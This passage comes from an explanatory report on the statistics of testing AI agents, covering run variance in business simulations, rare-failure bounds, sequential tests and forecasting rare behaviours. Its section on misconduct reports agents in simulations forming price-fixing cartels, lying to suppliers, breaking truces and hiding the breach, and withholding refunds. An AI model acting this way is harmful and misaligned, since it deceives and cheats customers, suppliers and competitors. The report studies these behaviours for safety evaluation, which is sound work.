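*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) suggests a larger rise in run-to-run variation, measured in money, as agents grow more capable. It gave 18 models five attempts each at running online stores for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. Two runs with the same actions end with the same amount of money, so nearly all the spread comes from the agents. The rest comes from small differences in how suppliers word their messages and in the delivery times they advertise.

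The six models with the highest averages had an average standard deviation of ¥264,000, compared with ¥143,000 for the next six, but their average relative spread was lower, at 41% rather than 61%. The best model finished with 14 times its starting money, compared with 2.4 times for the best in *Business Arena*, so early differences had more room to compound.

The table compares ten models that took both tests. It leaves out GLM 5.2, which ran at two settings in *E-Commerce Bench*, and two models that took that test only in preview versions.

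| Model | *Business Arena*: final ÷ starting money | Relative spread | *E-Commerce Bench*: final ÷ starting money | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1 | 28% | 14.3 | 22% |
| Fable 5 | 2.1 | 21% | 8.1 | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | 16% | 7.0 | 88% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.2 | 39% | 5.0 | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 | 38% | 2.7 | 42% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | 34% | 2.6 | 103% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.6 | 22% | 1.9 | 42% |
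| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.6 | 65% | 1.7 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 35% | 1.3 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.7 | 52% | 0.7 | 20% |

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest model in one simulation but among the most erratic in the other, *E-Commerce Bench*, where two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any money from sales had become available. If those two runs ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.17 million, more than any other model's average except GPT-5.6 Sol's. The standard deviation of ¥616,000 does not show that the results fell into two such different groups. Bankruptcy is an extreme form of path dependence because no later decision can reverse it.

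Kimi K2.6's small relative spread in the same test reflects consistent losses.

Relative spread rose and then fell across successive Qwen models. Qwen3.6-Plus averaged ¥47,000 with a spread of 60%. Qwen3.7-Max averaged ¥165,000 with a spread of 81%, and its five results ranged from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview averaged ¥416,000 with a spread of 27%. Reasoning effort also affected results. GLM 5.2 averaged ¥301,000 on its "high" setting but only ¥115,000 on "max", where its relative spread was also larger.

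#### What five runs can establish

These trends within a model family are suggestive at best, because five runs give a very imprecise estimate of spread. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. With five runs each, one model's standard deviation must be about 3.1 times another's for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In the invented example, the fourfold rise in dollar spread would just reach significance, but the halving of relative spread could easily be due to chance.

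The average of a few runs is also uncertain. If five runs average $8,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000, the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly $5,500 to $10,500. Intervals calculated this way may be too narrow when some runs end in bankruptcy, because the results are then far from normally distributed.

Five runs can still be enough to rank models that differ greatly. Pan and colleagues estimated the reliability of a score, meaning the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences between models. It was 0.63 for a single run and 0.89 for an average of five. When they split each model's ten runs into two sets of five, the top three models were the same in both sets in 98.7% of splits. But all the runs used the same simulated market, and other models might do better in a different one.

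Pan and colleagues also tested whether choosing between partly completed runs could improve the result. They copied a Qwen 3.8 Max Preview agent and its shop at regular intervals, continued from each copy several times and kept the two best. Choosing every five days led to a final net worth of $108,878, while choosing every day led to $93,111, about the same as the best of six uninterrupted runs. They conclude that a shop's position after one day doesn't reliably predict where it will finish, because deliveries and sales take time. That is plausible, but they ran only one search of each kind, and Qwen 3.8 Max had a standard deviation of about $51,000 in the main test.

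#### Distance from the best possible play

Current agents still perform well below what these simulations allow. In *Business Arena*, the best human-designed strategy ended with $436,000, more than twice the best model's average. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program. The existing results don't show whether the spread in money across runs will grow or shrink as agents approach the best strategies.

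*CEO Arena* (2026) publishes the cash balance over time for every run. Eight models ran competing companies in 27 markets of 500 days each, giving 24 results per model. Because the markets used three random seeds and different groups of rivals, the spread in a model's results combines its own inconsistency with differences in the conditions it faced.

### Misconduct in some runs and not others

Agents also vary in how they treat competitors and customers. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run rival vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Andon Labs has reported agents fixing prices, lying to suppliers and trying to make competitors dependent on them.

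Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Both models' behavior varied from run to run. If the two were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would arise about 10% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are 43% to 95% for Fable 5 and 10% to 65% for Opus 4.8, which overlap widely.

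Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to form a cartel. If each email had the same small, independent chance of starting one, sending six times as many would raise Opus 4.8's cartel rate from 4 in 12 runs to about 11 in 12. Andon Labs argues that activity only partly explains the difference, because the share of emails about coordination was more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. But an existing cartel leads to more emails about coordination, so this share doesn't measure how readily a model starts one.

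In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations and GPT-5.5 never did.

An agent's position can also change within a run. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Agreements to collude may last longer than refusals. In one run, Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% under such an agreement and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". Andon Labs says Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war against partners who lowered their prices. Counting the runs that contain a cartel doesn't measure how long cartels usually last, which is what matters for strategy lock-in.

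TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After breaking a truce with Kimi K3, it kept the breach secret for a week. It also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It could have broken about two truces in every run or nearly all 11 in a single run, and those patterns would call for different safeguards.

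#### Misconduct and capability

Such conduct has not risen steadily from one model to the next. According to Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected collusion on ethical grounds, while Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview deceived others and sought power over competitors. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other behaviour, much of which returned in Fable 5. Opus 5 ignored complaints that deserved refunds but, unlike Opus 4.6, did not falsely promise to pay them.

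Misconduct also did not reliably bring success. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five Arena runs but finished behind both rivals, including GPT-5.5, which joined none. Differences in training could explain this better than differences in capability.

A common objection is that the simulation encourages misconduct. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's role in Anthropic's safety tests, says the Arena prompt for Mythos Preview threatened to shut down agents that performed poorly. An agent given this prompt may reasonably infer that profit comes before everything else. The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation, and sometimes gave this as a reason why nobody would be hurt.

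This makes the results a poor guide to how often the same models would fix prices in an ordinary business. But the prompt doesn't explain why rivals in the same games behaved differently, or why Fable 5 formed cartels in some runs and not others. The prompt also didn't remove every limit, since Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Repeating the runs with a prompt that mentions legal duties as well as profit would show how much of the misconduct comes from the pressure.

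Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 were more favourable. According to the news site TechFeed, Anthropic's release material reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. Petersson, of Andon Labs, replied that nobody has established that models can tell simulations from real business as reliably as people tell video games from life. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may behave well in a standard audit but badly under competition.

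### Populations of agents

When many agents interact, the group can settle on different outcomes in different runs. *ODD+LLM* (2026) recreated a game in which 24 agents repeatedly meet in pairs and choose between two letters. Each agent gains 100 points if the pair's letters match and loses 50 if they don't. The researchers ran each version of the game with 20 random seeds. When tested individually, agents tended to choose M, but the group settled on Q in about two thirds of runs. A forecast based on the individual tests would therefore have been wrong for most groups.

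In July 2026, Qian found a sharper version of this in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*. Twenty copies of Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions in a line, numbered 0 to 15. The reward peaked at position 12, and only position 0 carried a separate bonus. Agents also earned a little for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian tried nine combinations of reward and bonus, each with eight random seeds.

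When the bonus was larger than the highest reward, every agent chose position 0 in all eight runs. When the reward was much larger, the agents gathered at or near its peak. When the two were close, the random seed determined where the group went. If, for example, seven of eight seeds led one way and the eighth led the other, a tester who ran only five of them would have a 3 in 8 chance of missing the exception.

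Qian had predicted that the group would move gradually closer to position 0 as the bonus grew. That required the agents to stay spread out, but they clustered in all 72 runs. The median variance in their positions was zero and the highest was 4.85, compared with 21.25 for agents spread evenly over the positions. The experiment used only one model, so it cannot show whether more capable agents are more sensitive to the seed.

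In a separate experiment, Qian had the agents bet against one another in a market. The prediction was that two copies with identical information would end with equal wealth, but they did not.

#### Likeness between agents

The clustering in Qian's first experiment shows why similarity between agents and variation between runs need to be measured separately. Agents within a run were nearly identical, yet with the same set-up the whole group could end up at one end of the line in one run and at the other end in another. Agents can also behave in opposite ways without varying between runs, as would happen if one model always bought a share and another always sold it.

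*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross and So, 2026) reports that traders based on more capable models behaved more alike in a simulated financial market. Adding more traders lowered the risk to the market when their shared reasoning was accurate, but their similarity became a danger when they all received the same misinformation, because they made the same mistakes together.

A standard formula shows how likeness limits the benefit of having many traders. If each of N traders places orders with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, then

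variance of the average order = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

As N grows, the variance falls towards σ²ρ and no further. With independent traders, this floor is zero.

If 100 traders place orders that each have a standard deviation of 1 unit and a correlation of 0.1 with one another, their average order has a standard deviation of 0.33. If they are replaced by 100 stronger traders whose orders each have half that standard deviation but a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the average order rises to 0.39. The market swings more even though each trader is steadier. Ross and So's finding that stronger models behave more alike is therefore not evidence that any one model's results vary less from run to run.

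*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) examined prices within a single market, using three groups of model traders in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers. In every trading round, prices varied much more than they do among human traders. The smallest and least capable model, GPT Small, came closest to the efficient price and traded most like people. The comparison covers only three groups, but it does not support the idea that more capable traders make a market more orderly.

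## How many runs a safety test needs

The number of runs a test needs depends on the question. Twelve runs were enough for Andon Labs to find that Claude Fable 5 sometimes forms price-fixing cartels, but too few to establish that it does so more often than Claude Opus 4.8. The table assumes independent runs and 95% confidence. Its comparisons also assume an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one exists.

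| Question | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| What is the agent's success rate, to within 10 percentage points? | 97 at most |
| Does one model succeed 60% of the time and another 50%? | About 385 per model |
| Will a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs appear at least once? | 299 |
| Is the rate of a behaviour that never appeared below 1%? | 299, all without the behaviour |
| Does one model misbehave in 1% of runs and another in 0.5%? | About 4,670 per model |

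### Rare and unseen behaviour

Suppose an agent does something harmful with probability p in each run. It avoids the behaviour in one run with probability 1 − p, and in n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | In 16 runs | In 32 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
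|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 81% | 97% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 15% | 28% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 2,995 |

The same equation gives an upper limit on the rate of a behaviour that never appeared. The highest rate p that would still produce n clean runs 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The limit is then about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

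| Clean runs | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Five clean runs are thus compatible with an agent that misbehaves nearly half the time. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that zero events do not mean zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Testers also have to decide what limit is acceptable. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false admissions among 20 test components and treats this as confirming safety, because the limit of 13.9% was below the 20% tolerance set in advance. That tolerance would be far too high for an agent that might delete a customer's data.

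A 95% limit means that an agent with a higher true rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the limit.

An agent must also misbehave at a rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that misbehaves in 0.5% of runs has only a 22% chance of completing 299 clean runs, and one that misbehaves in 0.1% has a 74% chance. Testers can account for this by allowing some failures. To show that the rate is below 1%, they need 473 runs if they allow one failure and 628 if they allow two, but they must choose the allowance before they see any results.

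Comparing two low rates takes many more runs than putting an upper limit on one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what eight public test suites of up to 2,100 prompts could establish. If the harmful behaviour occurs in 1% of responses, seven of the eight have a 95% chance of eliciting it at least once, but none has an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the rate. At 0.1%, none is large enough to elicit the behaviour reliably even once. These calculations treat prompts as independent, so they overstate what suites built from a few templates can establish.

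#### From clean tests to repeated attempts

A test for a dangerous ability is clean if the agent never succeeds. How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the agent can try again and how much progress it loses when it fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues worked this out for a 2024 test of two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four stages. Testers started each model ten times from the beginning of each stage, and each model failed all 40 of its runs.

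If success were equally likely at each stage, 40 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% per stage at 97.5% confidence, since (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ = 0.025. At that rate, the chance of passing all four stages in a row would be 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000.

Given this record, an agent that returns to the start after every failure has a less than 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one stage. If the agent keeps the stages it has passed, its chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. An agent that saves working files between tries is closer to the second case.

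Both limits assume that the prepared starting points are no harder than the ones the agent would reach by itself. They also assume that its chance of success at a stage never rises above the tested rate, as it might if the agent learned from earlier attempts. The test does not check either assumption.

### Comparing two models

Much current practice comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger set of possible questions. The practical guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws partly on Miller's work for its advice about sample sizes and paired comparisons.

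Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance. The number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

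Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting between models A and B, and ω² is the variance across questions in the true difference between them. For each model, σ² is the average run-to-run variance on a question and K is the number of repeats. With ω² = 1/9 and no run-to-run variance, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions.

Repeats reduce only the last two terms. Miller gives the example of a test with 198 questions, where ω² = 1/9 and σ² = 1/6 for both models. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference between the models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to about 6.6.

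This explains an apparent conflict with the earlier estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that about nine repeats of a 500-task benchmark are enough to detect a 2-point improvement. Their estimate applies only to those 500 tasks. If the tasks serve as a sample of all similar programming work and ω² is again 1/9, even unlimited repeats could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 4.2 points.

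*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) found a similar limit when testing whether models could improve the software that runs them. With 27 independent series of changes, the smallest average gain the study could detect was about 6.4 points. Unlimited repeats of each final test would have lowered this only to 5.9, although it would fall to 2.1 if the test scores are noisier than measured.

Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature to reduce noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under test, and can turn variation between runs into fixed differences between questions that more runs cannot average out. A model that chooses a harmful action in 40% of runs at its usual temperature might never choose it at temperature 0.

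### Why repeats are not independent evidence

Suppose an agent sabotages its work in 5% of runs overall, and a tester runs 25 scenarios five times each. If the rate is 5% in every scenario, the test has a 0.16% chance of missing the behaviour. But if the agent sabotages its work in every run of one scenario in 20 and never in the others, there is a 28% chance that the test includes none of the scenarios that trigger it, and repeating the same 25 scenarios more times would not lower that chance.

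The design effect measures how much information repeats lose in this way. Let each result have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The variance of the average of m runs is

[mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the design effect. Dividing the total number of runs by it gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative about the average. The correlation r is also the share of total variance that lies between scenarios. It is 0 if all scenarios have the same success rate, and 1 if each scenario gives the same result on every run.

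With 25 scenarios, five runs each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 125 runs carry as much information about the average as 42 independent runs. Other ways of dividing 125 runs give very different results:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 | 125 |
| 25 | 5 | 42 |
| 5 | 25 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 125 | 2.0 |

However many times a tester repeats the 25 scenarios, the equivalent number never exceeds 25/r, or 50.

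*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a workshop paper by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, gives an example with real agents. GPT-5 attempted each of the 26 hardest tasks in the GAIA benchmark 64 times and succeeded in 44% of runs. One of the paper's formulas, which treats all 1,664 runs as independent, would give a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. The published interval, from 28% to 60%, is nearly seven times as wide because it reflects the small number of tasks.

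Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If all 125 runs in the earlier example were independent and none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.4%. Using 42 runs instead raises the limit to 6.9%, but Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. With r = 0.5, the model's upper limit on the average failure rate is 5.2%. But the tester cannot estimate r for a behaviour from a test with no failures, so they have to assume a value or take one from a related behaviour.

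#### Many actions in one run

Actions within a run are even less independent. In *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, an agent that carries its own history in context "readily settles into a repeated policy". Forty choices in one session may therefore reveal little more than one choice would. Some sessions also had too few trials. One test of moral preferences had only six, but needed about 50 to detect the effect found in people.

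Strategy lock-in makes the whole run the natural unit to count. Likewise, Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred attack prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial. A second trial would have to start over with a different operator or random seed.

### When to add scenarios and when to add repeats

If scenarios are free and the aim is to estimate an average over many situations, the best plan is to run each one once and add more scenarios. For N scenarios with R runs each, the variance of the average is

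(variance between scenarios + average variance within scenarios / R) / N

If the total number of runs is fixed, the within-scenario part of the estimate's variance stays the same however the tester divides the runs among scenarios, while the between-scenario part shrinks as the number of scenarios grows.

Realistic scenarios are seldom free, since someone has to build the files, tools and simulated colleagues and check that the scoring works. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the number of repeats that makes the average most precise for a given budget. In terms of r, it is

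R = √[(1 − r)/r × cost of a scenario / cost of a run]

Suppose a team has $100,000, a scenario costs $2,000 to build, a run costs $100 and r = 0.5. The formula gives 4.5 repeats.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios the team can afford | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 67 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 48 |

The plan with 500 runs is hardly more informative about the average than the plan with 47.

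Zhou and colleagues measured r for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem and prompt. Values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and about 80% of problems had either five passes or five failures. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by at most 14%. Treating all runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as needed for predicting results on new problems. Those intervals were still about twice as wide as needed for measuring performance on the same 99 problems, because differences in difficulty add no uncertainty when the set of problems is fixed.

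These numbers come from short coding tasks at a low temperature, and r can be much lower for agents. Mustahsan and colleagues found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests searching and combining documents, r was 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for GPT-4o, both with web search. GPT-5 was more accurate (77% compared with 64%), but its variance between runs was also higher (about 0.09 compared with 0.06). This is a small exception to the usual pattern, in which more accurate models vary less between runs on a fixed test. The researchers counted any run that took over two minutes as a failure, which may partly explain this exception.

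Repeating a scenario is more useful than adding new ones when the test is meant to assess that particular scenario. A company that plans to let an agent manage its payroll needs to know how often the agent gets payroll wrong, and results from 200 unrelated jobs are a poor substitute. Measuring r also requires a few repeats. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two or three runs of half the problems predicted r on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

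A score from too few scenarios can be nearly meaningless. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro tried each of 119 Chinese chess positions three times and succeeded in 22.1% of attempts. Its score on random sets of ten positions mostly ranged from 3.3% to 43.3%. With sets of 100, the range narrowed to between 19.7% and 24.3%, but those sets shared most of their positions. For sets of 100 new positions, the range would be about two and a half times as wide.

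### Why 8, 16 or 32 runs are too few for rare behaviour

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that 8 to 16 trials per task are enough for structured tasks and 32 or more for complex reasoning. They chose these numbers because their estimate of r stopped changing much at those points. These are not the numbers of runs needed to measure a success rate accurately, and they are unrelated to rare behaviour.

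Even for r, the advice is probably too cautious. The paper estimates the variance between tasks from each task's average score, but with T trials, those averages also contain run-to-run noise with a variance equal to the within-task variance divided by T. The estimate of r therefore starts too high and falls as T grows. The table compares the published estimates for the hardest GAIA tasks with the values this error alone would produce, calculated from the results at 64 trials.

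| Trials per task | GPT-4o, published | GPT-4o, expected from the error | GPT-5, published | GPT-5, expected from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.382 | 0.402 | 0.658 | 0.659 |
| 8 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| 16 | 0.322 | 0.326 | 0.631 | 0.635 |
| 32 | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 64 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.629 | 0.629 |

The close match suggests that most of the slow convergence comes from the formula. Zhou and colleagues subtract the extra noise, which helps explain why they needed only two or three runs.

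An average can also look stable because the test has missed a rare event. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, there is an 85% chance that 16 runs will all be clean. The measured rate p̂ is then zero, and so is the usual standard error, √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], where n is the number of runs. Yet 16 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 17%, and 32 with up to 9%.

Precision that is adequate for an average is also too coarse for the rate of a rare event. Estimating any success rate to within 10 percentage points takes at most 97 runs. That is precise enough to distinguish 50% from 70%, but not 0.1% from 5%. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 runs.

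### What Bayesian methods add

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the tester believed before the test. They suit small tests because they do not require normally distributed errors, and they can pool information across scenarios.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed, from only a few runs per task. It fits a mixture of beta distributions to the success rates of all the tasks, then calculates pass^k for any k. If a safety test counted a run as a success when the agent behaved well, pass^60 would be the chance of 60 good runs in a row. With five runs per task, the method cut the average error in pass^60 and a related measure from 13.7 points to 1.4 on 3,600 science questions, and from 12.9 points to 4.8 on 30 competition mathematics problems.

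The method cannot make up for a shortage of tasks. With 30 tasks and five runs each, its 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. It also does not help if every run succeeds, because the best-fitting model is then one in which the agent never fails.

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its prior from earlier public results and updates it with at most 31 new outcomes. This reduced prediction error by 24.6% compared with always guessing 50%, which is a weak baseline.

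When a behaviour never appears in testing, the prior can easily determine the upper limit on its rate. After five clean runs, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of 39%. A more optimistic prior, the beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, gives 2.8%. But that prior put the limit at 3.0% before the test began, so the five runs barely lowered it.

### The cost of long runs

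*AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a framework for testing agents, puts the cost of a trial at $0.01 to $1.00. That range may be right for short tasks, but an agent that works for hours costs more. The table uses $100 per long run as an illustration.

| Aim, for one scenario | Runs | Cost at $1 per run | Cost at $100 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound an unseen behaviour at 10% | 29 | $29 | $2,900 |
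| Bound it at 1% | 299 | $299 | $29,900 |
| Bound it at 0.1% | 2,995 | $2,995 | $299,500 |
| Compare rates of 1% and 0.5% in two models | 9,340 | $9,340 | $934,000 |

Setting an upper bound of 1% on the behaviour's rate in each of 25 scenarios would take 7,475 runs and cost $747,500. Running the 25 scenarios five times each would cost $12,500, plus $50,000 to build them at $2,000 each. If the behaviour never appeared in those runs and r were 0.5, the upper bound on the average rate would be about 5%, but the rate in any single scenario could still be as high as 45%.

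Time also limits how many runs a team can do and check. If each run lasts eight hours and 50 can run at once, 299 runs take two days and 2,995 take 20. A person who spends half an hour checking each transcript would need about 150 hours for 299 runs and 1,500 for 2,995. Automated judges are faster, but their mistakes matter more when the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs and a judge wrongly flags 1% of good runs, there will be about as many false alarms as real cases.

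### Stopping early without biasing the result

The usual calculations assume that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance, so they don't hold if the tester limits these costs by stopping as soon as the result looks clear. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, and a team starts a new batch of 299 whenever a batch contains a failure. Each batch has only a 5% chance of having no failures, but the team has a 40% chance of getting at least one such clean batch in ten tries. Reporting only the clean batch would mislead readers about how often the agent misbehaves.

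Stopping at a failure can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of runs, and a tester stops at the first failure and reports one failure in N runs. The reported rate will average 4.7%, because early failures produce very high estimates. A tester who plans to stop at the fifth failure can report 4/(N − 1), which is correct on average.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which was designed for early stopping, keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than another, and ends when the score reaches either of two limits. *AgentAssay* applies it to a choice between success rates of 90% and 80%. Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, to the score, and each success subtracts 0.12. If the test is allowed to fail a good agent 5% of the time and pass a bad one 10% of the time, the agent passes when the score falls to −2.25, as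 it does after 20 straight successes, and fails when the score rises to 2.89.

The paper's formulas give an average of about 54 runs at either success rate, although its worked example gives 52 runs at one rate and 34 at the other. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 100 to achieve the same error rates.

Some published savings from sequential testing are larger because they are measured against a fixed test with more runs than it needs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that a sequential test needs roughly 58 sessions to distinguish success rates of 85% and 95%, compared with 184 for a fixed test. The 184 comes from a conservative formula for a different task, estimating a rate to within 10 points. A standard fixed test for distinguishing the two rates, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, needs about 90 sessions.

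#### Checking results after every run

Wald's test requires the tester to follow its stopping rule. Newer methods remain valid even if the tester checks the results after every run and stops for any reason. They use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a fair game.

Take the hypothesis that an agent misbehaves in at least 1% of runs. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is only 0.1%. Each clean run multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

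0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

so the gambler gains nothing on average. With a higher rate, the gambler loses. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the result that makes this useful, Ville's inequality: if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore watch the total continuously and reject the hypothesis, at the 5% level, whenever it reaches $20.

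| Failures so far | Runs needed with a number fixed in advance | Runs needed with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

The extra runs are needed so that the test can continue after a failure. A gambler who instead bets that the agent never misbehaves reaches $20 after 299 clean runs, but loses everything at the first failure. The ordinary test that allows no failures is therefore safe to monitor as it runs, provided that it ends at the first failure and nobody restarts it.

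Testers who want an estimate can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point in the test. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) tried to narrow these intervals faster by using earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions, but choosing questions at random sometimes worked better.

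Switching to Bayesian statistics does not automatically solve the problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that Bayes factors, the Bayesian measure of evidence for one hypothesis over another, are unaffected by the rule for when to stop testing only under certain conditions.

Sequential methods also need independent results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) handles correlated items by betting once on each independent episode. In an agent test meant to cover many situations, each bet would be on a new scenario, with all its repeats combined into one score. Betting separately on five repeats of one scenario would count much of the same evidence five times.

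## How to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data in one of every 100,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing this failure, yet a million uses will produce about ten cases. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Testers can estimate the rate of a failure too rare to appear in a test by extrapolating from near misses in ordinary runs, or by deliberately making the failure more common and then correcting the estimate for that increase.

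### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from near misses. A single response either shows a harmful behaviour or doesn't, but every query has some probability of producing it. Two queries that both got safe responses may have probabilities of one in a million and one in 10,000. The method has five steps:

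1. Estimate the probability p of the behaviour for each test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and record S(ψ), the share of test queries that score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability as p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

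The result is a forecast of the highest probability among n queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which produces the straight line.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the highest probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. On a line through these two points, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, as from 6 to 4.

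| Queries | Exponent | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
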